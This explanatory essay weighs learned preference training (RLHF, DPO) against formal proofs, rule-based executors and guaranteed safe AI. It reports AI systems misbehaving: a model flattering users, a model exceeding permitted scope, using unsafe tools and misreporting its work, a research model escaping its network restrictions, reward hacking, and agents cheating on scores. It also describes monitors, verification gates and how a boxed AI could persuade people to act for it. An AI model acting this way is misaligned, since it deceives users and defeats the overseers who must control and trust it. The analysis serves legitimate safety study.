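# Could fixed rules or formal proofs replace learned preferences in AI alignment?

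## What would be replaced and what would replace it

AI alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. Developers align the large language models behind chatbots and software agents mostly by training. They first train a model to predict text, which gives it general knowledge, and then train it further to produce outputs that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly. This further training is learned preference optimisation. Its two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores the model's outputs with a second model fitted to human rankings, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on ranked pairs of outputs without a separate scoring model.

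This training already uses written rules. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes current practice as a combination of instructions and feedback. In Constitutional AI, for example, people write principles that guide how a model revises and judges responses, and those judgements are then used in training. But rules used this way only shape what the model tends to do, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

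Some researchers and developers want to rely on something firmer than a learned tendency. Some want mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits. Others want a rule-based executor, a conventional program outside the model that applies written rules to each action the model proposes and then carries it out, changes it or refuses it. Whether either could replace learned preferences depends a good deal on what "replace" means and on what a proof or a rule provides.

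### A proof about one small program

Suppose a function, max, should return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. The whole program is one line: if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise return b.

A formal specification is a statement in a mathematical language of what a program must or must not do. For max, writing r for the result, it has three parts:

r ≥ a, and r ≥ b, and (r = a or r = b).

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of the program meets this specification for every case the model covers. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is one of the inputs and at least as large as both. Otherwise, b is larger and the program returns b, which meets the specification for the same reason. Every pair of whole numbers falls under one case or the other, so the proof covers all of them. Testing every pair would be impossible in practice, because two 64-bit whole numbers can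 form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years.

Suppose someone writing the specification forgets the third part and asks only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. A program that returns |a| + |b|, the sum of the two numbers with any minus signs removed, meets this plausible description of max for all whole numbers, but given 3 and 5 it returns 8 instead of 5. The proof is correct, and a better prover would not help, because the mistake is in the specification. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal specification requires and what people want. It is easy to spot in a three-part formula about two numbers.

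People usually check long proofs with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. This checking is mechanical, even though finding a proof can be very hard. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say that a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, and point out that users need to understand only that code, not the proof or the system it concerns. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rest much of their case on proofs being easier to check than to find. An AI system that nobody understands or trusts could supply the proofs, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of its source.

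People must still trust everything that has to be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold in practice, which is called the trusted base. For max, this includes the specification, the assumption that the inputs are whole numbers, the proof checker, the compiler that turns the source code into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. Any of these can fail while the proof stays valid. If someone calls max on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, one input may be the special value "not a number", which is not larger than, smaller than or equal to anything, so no result can meet the specification. Hardware can fail too, sometimes because of an attack. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by compromising the physical properties of the underlying machines.

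### Deterministic, rule-based and verified

Writing on AI control tends to conflate determinism, rule-following and formal verification. *Phionyx* (2026), a proposal for a control layer around language models, describes earlier research on "deterministic AI" as work on rule-based systems, symbolic reasoning and constraint satisfaction. But a system can be deterministic without following any written rule, and it can have either property without anyone having proved anything about it.

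A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the state are the same. A neural network with fixed weights can meet that definition. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and chance normally enters when the software draws a token at random from those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the draw, so the software always picks the most probable token. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how users of SGLang, a program for serving models, can fix the random seed of a request, which makes even sampled output repeatable. Determinism doesn't make an output right, because a deterministic model that answers a request dangerously will give the same dangerous answer every time.

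In practice, even temperature zero does not quite guarantee the same output each time. Computers round floating-point numbers, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation mainly to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen. Whether the server is deterministic therefore depends on what the "state" in the definition includes. It can be called deterministic if the whole batch counts as input, but not from the viewpoint of a single user, who cannot see the other requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect, though with only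 one prompt, which cannot show how often it occurs. At temperature zero, the prompt produced the same text alone and in three kinds of batch, but in a batch of eight identical prompts the output diverged at the 58th token.

Engineers can remove the effect by fixing the order of addition whatever the batch size. LMSYS reports that this slows processing by about 34% on average, down from the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem. That seems right, so determinism alone is a modest claim for a safety design. Extra computing can make a model deterministic, but it leaves the model's learned weights and faults unchanged.

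A system is rule-based if it decides by conditions that people wrote and can read. A rulebook that requires airport staff to search one bag in twenty at random is rule-based but not deterministic, and probably nobody has proved anything about it. Some AI proposals are similar. *Think Before You Act* (2026) inserts written governance rules into the text a model receives at every call. People can read and amend the rules without retraining the model, but a language model still has to interpret them. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) lets an action go ahead only if it meets explicit thresholds, and estimates the relevant quantities by simulating many random outcomes (Monte Carlo evaluation). Unless the same random draws recur, a borderline action could pass one evaluation and fail the next.

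Even when rules run in a deterministic program, verifying them is a separate step. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) describes a rule-based kernel that surrounds an untrusted model and checks things such as budgets and permissions. It calls the kernel's design small and verifiable, which means that someone could carry out a proof. A list of permissions can contradict itself, omit a case or contain a typing error, and the program will apply the error every time.

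A verified system need not be deterministic. A program that shuffles a pack of cards by swapping randomly chosen pairs produces different output from run to run, and it applies no list of permitted and forbidden acts. But one can prove that every shuffled pack holds the same 52 cards, because a swap neither adds nor removes a card. Proofs can also bound the chance of failure. The Miller–Rabin test uses random numbers to decide whether a large odd number is prime. It never rejects a prime, and mathematicians have proved that each round accepts a non-prime with probability at most 1/4, so twenty independent rounds bring the risk below one in a trillion. Dalrymple and colleagues count such proven bounds as guarantees, alongside proofs that a failure cannot happen.

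A deterministic function can also give an uncertain answer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a compliance policy as a deterministic function that outputs the probability that an agent's next action would violate the policy. The same action in the same circumstances always receives the same probability, but that probability may be inaccurate, and the paper lists calibration among the open problems.

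### "Never" and "eventually"

Specifications contain two kinds of requirement, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished informally. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) starts from this distinction. *A liveness example in TLA+* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) illustrates both properties with traffic lights. The safety property is that the north–south and east–west lights are never green together, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green.

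The formal definitions turn on what a finite record can show. Write σ for an endless run of a program, a sequence of states, and P for the set of runs that have the desired property. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some point i such that no continuation β after that point brings the run back:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for all β, σ[..i]β ∉ P.

Once both lights have been green together, nothing later can undo it, and a recording up to that moment proves the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

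for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider observes that "nobody is forever denied a resource" is not a safety property. No wait, however long, proves that the rule has been broken, just as a driver who has waited an hour at a red light has no proof that it will never change. Adding a deadline solves this problem. "Nobody waits longer than a stated maximum" is a safety property, because a record of a longer wait shows that the rule was broken.

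His paper also explains why the distinction matters for executors. A mechanism that can only watch a program's steps and halt it can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about later steps. One of his examples, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, could apply to a present-day agent. A monitor with two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", can enforce it.

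Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of this sort is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For max, "returns the right answer" splits into "never returns a wrong answer" and "eventually returns something". A version of max that runs forever and returns nothing satisfies the safety property. In the same way, an executor that refuses every action breaks no prohibition, and a proof of this would be correct but useless to anyone who wanted work done. However, Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly use "safety" more broadly than in formal methods, to include the most important requirements of correct behaviour, so one of their safety specifications may also require that something eventually happens.

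### Three strengths of the claim

Full replacement means relying on no preference-trained component for safety. The system may still contain such a component. For example, a language model trained with RLHF could propose plans, provided the proof or the executor would keep the system safe even if the model were hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to endorsing full replacement without reservation. They call preference fine-tuning valuable but inadequate and describe proof as "the only path" to guaranteed control of AI at or above human level. They also expect that most of the powerful systems people eventually deploy will not be neural networks, because proofs about the inner workings of such networks look too hard.

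Partial replacement would use rules or proofs only for named hazards and leave the rest to training. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples they regard as achievable early, including a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. If the synthesiser proof holds, the learned preferences of any model that sends it orders no longer matter for those pathogens, though they matter as much as before for everything else the model does.

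Under the third claim, developers add rules and proofs as further barriers around a preference-trained model but still rely on the training. *Think Before You Act* belongs here, since it calls RLHF essential for general safety and adds runtime rules because training can fail under attack or in unfamiliar situations. The arrangement in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), also belongs here. It puts logical checks on a learned agent's plans, and shields and permission gates on its actions.

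Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Suppose a bank puts an executor in front of a preference-trained agent and no forbidden payment goes through for a year. That supports addition, but it does not yet support partial replacement for payments, because the agent may seldom have proposed a forbidden payment, and its training may be the reason. To separate the executor's effect from the training's, the bank would have to put a model without that training, or one trying to cheat, behind the same executor. Even a perfect result would not support full replacement, since the rules don't cover whether the agent gives customers honest advice. Conversely, showing that no one can write a specification for honest advice would refute full replacement for that agent but would not weaken the case for the payment rule.

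The main positions partly defend different claims. Defenders of learned preference optimisation hold that people can recognise good behaviour they cannot write down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recounts that RLHF arose for tasks where writing a reward function by hand is difficult. Critics such as Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, answer that developers can test the resulting models but cannot guarantee them. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings. Advocates of executors would control what an agent may do from outside the model, at the moment it acts, as in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) and *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026). Sceptics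 about proof doubt that the most ambitious version is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is unconvinced that "provably safe" general AI is feasible. Many people want to combine several methods. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, argue that guarantees are necessary for safety-critical AI but still recommend a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

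## The case for learned preference optimisation

### From comparisons to a trained model

Learned preference optimisation requires little from the people who supply the preferences. Someone reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. They don't have to explain the choice or define what makes an answer good.

RLHF turns a large collection of these choices into scores. Write x for a prompt, and a and b for two answers to it. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a hidden score r, called its reward. The chance that a person prefers a to b depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

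P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, so people would be equally likely to pick either answer. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so people would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding 10 to every reward would change none of these predictions, so a reward of zero has no special meaning.

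Nobody can observe r directly, so developers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to approximate it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give the standard recipe. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the recorded comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. If the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, that comparison adds a loss of about 0.31. If it puts the rejected answer ahead by 1, the loss is about 1.31. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

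The last step trains the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. But pushing the score as high as possible tends to make the answers worse, because the reward model is only an approximation and the training exploits its errors. This is called reward hacking. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, cite an experiment in which rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a learned reward model, which suggests that such models often pick up simple cues of this kind. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

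maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π denotes the probabilities that the model in training gives to possible answers, and π_ref denotes the starting model's probabilities. E is the average over prompts and answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref and is zero when they are the same. β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

This problem has an exact solution:

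π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the solution favours the better answer by e to 1, or about 73% to 27% between the two. With β = 0.1 it favours that answer by e¹⁰ to 1, about 22,000 to 1. A low β makes the model act on small differences in reward, and some of those differences are mistakes.

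DPO follows from rearranging this solution so that the reward appears in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the preference formula gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)]).

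Developers can now adjust the language model directly until this formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. As Wang and Xiong note, this eliminates the reward model. DPO still depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption and on whoever made the choices, and in its ordinary form it learns only from answers in the recorded pairs.

### Judgement without a definition

Defenders of this method argue that good conduct is easier to recognise than to define. Wang and Xiong contrast this with mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against explicit criteria. Human preferences about ordinary answers are often ambiguous and subjective, and companies that write rules to capture those preferences rely on expensive expertise.

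Courts have long faced the same difficulty. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a language model to a judge deciding a negligence claim. The judge consults statutes, then earlier cases, and weighs the competing interests where several readings fit equally well. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain why legislation can't remove the need for this weighing. Lawmakers don't know which situations will arise, and they haven't settled what they would want in those they never imagined. On this view, the recorded comparisons serve as precedents, and training extends them to new cases. The analogy is imperfect because a judge publishes reasons that others can examine, while a reward model outputs only a number.

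If preferences resist definition, writing them down should be hard, and Wang and Xiong's experiment gives some idea of how hard. They had a reasoning model explain why one answer beat another in 256 sampled comparisons, extracted rule-like statements from the explanations, and merged the duplicates. A smaller language model then judged which rules each new answer satisfied, and the fraction satisfied was added to the learned reward. With the rules, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, rose to 21.6%, from 16.8% for the best version without them. Part of the gain may come from the requirement that an answer also be concise to earn credit for a rule.

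The same experiment shows how much judgement a written rule can leave open. Wang and Xiong asked the smaller model 100 times, with random sampling, whether a given answer satisfied a given rule. On average, about 83% of the verdicts agreed with the majority, which they call a high degree of consistency. Roughly one verdict in six still went the other way, even though the rule and the answer were the same each time.

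Defenders also claim that a learned model can judge cases no rule-writer foresaw, but the evidence for this is more mixed. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested open models from the Qwen3 family on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. On MaliciousEducator, a set of harmful requests posing as educational material, the model with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) responded safely to only 6.7% of the prompts. Its training had not carried over to this disguise. When the researchers put OpenAI's usage policies in front of each request, the figure rose to 66.7%. It reached 93.3% with a guideline that the model had written from a small set of labelled examples and revised after its own errors.

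A written text therefore did what training alone had not, which favours the rule-writers. But learned models both wrote the best text and applied it. The wording also mattered. The guideline written by the 4-billion-parameter model allowed it to respond as usual to clearly fictional prompts, and harmful requests are often disguised as fiction. Replacing that guideline with the larger model's raised the smaller model's combined score on another set, WildJailbreak, from 0.776 to 0.928. The score averages safety on harmful prompts and willingness to answer harmless ones. Wang and colleagues then used example answers and DPO to train the guideline's effects into the two larger models, which kept a gain of 13 to 14 points on WildJailbreak without being shown the guideline. This supports a modest version of the defenders' claim, that developers can teach a model a new distinction from a few hundred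 examples, though someone first has to notice the attack.

### Written rules inside training

AI labs have combined rules with learned preferences for years. Wang and Xiong describe four such methods, and Wang and colleagues describe deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons over a written safety policy.

| Method | What people write | What decides whether an answer complies |
|---|---|---|
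| Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | General principles | A language model, which revises answers and chooses between them |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Rules of behaviour | A reward model fitted to human raters' reports of violations |
| Rule-based rewards (OpenAI) | Policy rules split into simple propositions | A fitted linear model, which combines the propositions into a reward |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | A safety policy | The model itself, by reasoning about the policy |
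| DeepSeek-R1's rewards (DeepSeek) | Tests of accuracy and format | Automatic checks |

DeepSeek went furthest towards fixed rules. For reasoning tasks, it used automatic checks instead of a neural reward model, because a learned reward model makes reward hacking more likely. Such checks work when a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. The other four methods deal with conduct that is harder to check, and each relies partly on a component fitted to data.

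In all five cases, though, the rule acts on the model's weights. Training a model on the rule "never send customer records to an outside address" makes it less likely to send such messages, including some that the rule's author never described, but doesn't block any of them. A rule-based executor with the same rule blocks every message that meets the coded condition, but not a violation that falls outside it, such as a message paraphrasing the records. The dispute is therefore partly about where a rule should act, and someone who accepts constitutions in training has no reason in principle to reject a permission check at run time.

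### The record of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout ended on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

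OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, whether users like them and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

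For example, suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If approval has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 2 to 1.6. If the weight rises to 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2, even though neither signal has changed. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

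Critics can point out that a written rule against sycophancy already existed and that training departed from it anyway. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against it. It is hard to see how a system that executes fixed rules would have applied this one better, since whether a reply is kind or flattering depends on what it says and who is reading it.

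The episode also supports the defenders' first premise, though it reflects poorly on OpenAI. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they could not yet define the problem. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the model because its automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. The company has since said that it will block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

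In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model built for long tasks with little supervision. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as better at completing complex tasks and worse at staying within the limits users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify the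 evaluations.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This looks like the weighting problem of 2025, but with too much weight on persistence instead of user approval. Testing caught the fault before release this time, which is to the credit of OpenAI's process, but the fault itself is evidence against any claim that the training reliably improves along with the model. OpenAI has not yet established the cause, so it is unclear how far learned preferences, rather than the other rewards, are to blame.

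A separate incident that month reflects badly on both training and external barriers. Mint reports that on 20 September an internal OpenAI research model, which was supposed to work offline, got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

Anthropic's record shows that a favourable alignment assessment does not rule out serious misbehaviour. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties in that model and described the more capable Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic was explaining incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, and it wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has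 added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the limits to succeed. Its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again referred to increased uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that training can repair such faults. In the study, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, apply it to a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour on one processor, and see the model's scores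 on three to five benchmarks. The agents could use any kind of training, so the study tests whether further training can fix known faults, not whether RLHF or DPO in particular can.

For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that starts at 0.60 and reaches 0.94 has closed 85% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of one gap and 10% of another gives 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. They also excluded any method that clearly damaged general ability.

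On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly to Petri, which simulates long adversarial conversations. In a smaller trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, bringing its scores on these ten failures close to the released model's.

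The comparison with human researchers is weaker than it first looks. According to Anthropic's published summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually inflated by luck. Chen and colleagues make both points and decline to treat the figures as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score, and excluded those runs.

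The study's earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed more than the present one, and the narrower wording fits the evidence better. All ten failures already had names and ways to measure them, whereas OpenAI's release checks included no measure of sycophancy when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o. Beyond such measurable cases, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned a model. Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks partly to avoid this danger, so we can learn little about it from their success.

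### A statistical guarantee for a learned measure

Spelda and Stritecky object that developers can test preference-trained models but cannot guarantee them. Chittepu and colleagues respond with high-confidence safe RLHF, a version of RLHF that comes with a proof about the model it produces.

It uses two sets of comparisons. People choose the more helpful of two answers, which yields a reward model, and also the more harmful, which yields a cost model fitted with the same Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers then divide their prompts into two groups. With one group they train the language model to earn as much reward as possible while a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost stays under a limit. They keep the other group for a safety test. The trained model answers those m prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the test computes an upper bound on the average cost:

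U = mean cost + t · s / √m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen level of confidence. If U is at or below the limit, taken here as zero, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit is at most δ, which the user picks in advance.

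With δ set to 0.1, they ran the procedure 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it never returned a model that was unsafe by this criterion. This is barely enough to support the promise, because even if the runs were fully independent, no failures in 30 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 9.5%. In another experiment, they tightened the cost limit in steps from 0 to −12. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the safety test, missed the two strictest. They ran that comparison only once.

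The proof bounds the average cost, so a model can pass even if it occasionally gives extremely harmful answers. Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of −1 to 990 of 1,000 test answers and a cost of 50, indicating extreme harm, to the other ten. The mean is −0.49 and the upper bound at δ = 0.1 is about −0.28, so the model being tested passes.

That measure is itself learned, and the proof does not connect it to actual harm. If the cost model gives low scores to a dangerous kind of answer, a model that produces such answers will pass the test. The position of zero is also uncertain, because comparisons determine only differences between costs, as they do for rewards. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so nothing in their training loss places zero at the boundary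 between harmful and harmless.

The proof also assumes that the average cost in the sample follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. If the costs have known limits, a different inequality makes that assumption unnecessary. A more serious condition is that prompts sent after release must come from the same distribution as those in the test. People who search for jailbreaks deliberately change that distribution. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may reword them to evade detection.

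## The case for guaranteed safe AI

Chittepu and colleagues prove a limit on the average score that a model's answers receive. Their proof doesn't cover what happens once someone acts on an answer, or once an agent sends a payment or starts a machine. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want guarantees that cover those effects and hold whatever the AI system has learned to prefer.

### What counts as a guarantee

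In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the guarantee comes from combining three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The definition also allows several world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when it is unclear which is right.

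A typical guarantee can be written like this:

for every world w that the model allows, P_w(π violates φ) ≤ ε.

Here π is what the AI system proposes to do, φ is the specification, and ε is the largest chance of violating it that people will accept. If ε is zero, the verifier has to show that no violation can happen.

Engineers in other fields usually work with a small positive ε. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?* that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in the next ten years, provided nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. She wants AI developers to be able to make similar statements. The stated weight serves as the world model here, because the guarantee doesn't cover heavier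 loads.

### From proposal to permission

The AI system that does the work sits behind what Ammann calls a verification gate. Given a problem, the system proposes either a single action or a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions over some period. The verifier works out the proposal's effects in the world model and compares them with the specification. The gate blocks the proposal unless the chance of a violation is low enough. Ben Goldhaber, the other author in the interview, thinks the leading self-driving car companies already do versions of this.

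Earlier researchers hoped to "box" a dangerous AI by letting it only answer questions. Ammann thinks this helps little, because a system that only talks can still persuade people to act for it. The gate evaluates a proposal's effects, whatever channel it comes through. When the proposal is something for people to read, its effects depend on what they come to believe, which is hard for the world model to predict.

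People must agree on the specification and on ε before the gate can work, which Ammann considers an advantage. Outsiders can dispute a written assumption or an explicit risk threshold, whereas today a single research team may privately decide that a model seems safe enough.

AI could do much of the work. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the original plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), though the programme has since changed course. Under the plan, the most capable AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and turn a powerful model into a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. The models would output the proofs as certificates, which a formally verified proof checker would examine. Teams of people would audit the world model, because every certificate depends on it.

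After deployment, the operators keep comparing events with the world model's predictions. If the two diverge, a more cautious backup system takes over. Ammann says that the paper's authors don't all give this part the same emphasis, but it is hard to see how the rest could be safe without it, because the certificate doesn't cover situations that the world model left out. The backup can also prevent harm only if the divergence shows up first.

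### A DNA synthesiser, from order to certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example that is simple enough to follow from start to finish: a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The details and numbers here are invented.

Suppose a language model designs a gene for an industrial enzyme and sends the sequence, written in DNA's four chemical letters, to the machine. The specification lists forbidden sequences and requires every 50-letter stretch of DNA the machine makes to differ from every 50-letter stretch of those sequences in at least six letters. The world model describes the machine's chemistry, which sometimes puts a wrong letter in the strand. Engineers have established that, for any one order, the chance that at least one 50-letter stretch has more than two wrong letters is at most one in a million.

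The verifier compares each stretch of the order with the list and requires at least eight letters to differ. Two wrong letters can remove at most two of those differences, so at least six remain in the finished strand. A violation would therefore take more than two wrong letters in one stretch, and the certificate can put the chance of this at no more than one in a million. Synthesis begins only after a checker inside the machine confirms the certificate.

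For a machine that fills 10,000 orders a year, the same bound adds up to 1% a year, so people need to decide whether their ε applies to an order, a year or the machine's lifetime. The certificate also covers only this machine and this list, so it can't rule out a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

Tegmark and Omohundro want gates like this at many points. They imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, the design software would release only designs with a safety proof, the chips in data centres would run only certified programs, and the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof. They use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that checks a formal specification before acting. The software would be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a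 program comes with a proof that it meets its specification.

With several gates, if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. However, each gate needs its own specification, and some are much harder to write than others. Comparing an order with a list is routine, but proving that a newly designed virus is safe for people would require a mathematical description of how it behaves in the human body.

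### How detailed the world model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. They rank specifications and verifiers on similar scales.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
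| 2 | A machine-learned generative model of causes and effects |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification applies to all possible worlds |

A chatbot whose safety rests on preference training alone is at level 0, and the definition excludes it because there is no world model for a guarantee to refer to. Taken literally, the definition includes every level from 1 up. But a proof about a black-box simulator is only as reliable as the simulator, and nobody can find the simulator's errors by reading it.

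The ARIA plan aims for roughly level 3. Dalrymple wants a common mathematical language in which experts and AI systems can write models together and connect them. For example, a model of an epidemic should connect to a model of the power grid, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. He doesn't expect people to write by hand everything a model might need to contain, which he regards as the mistake of early AI research.

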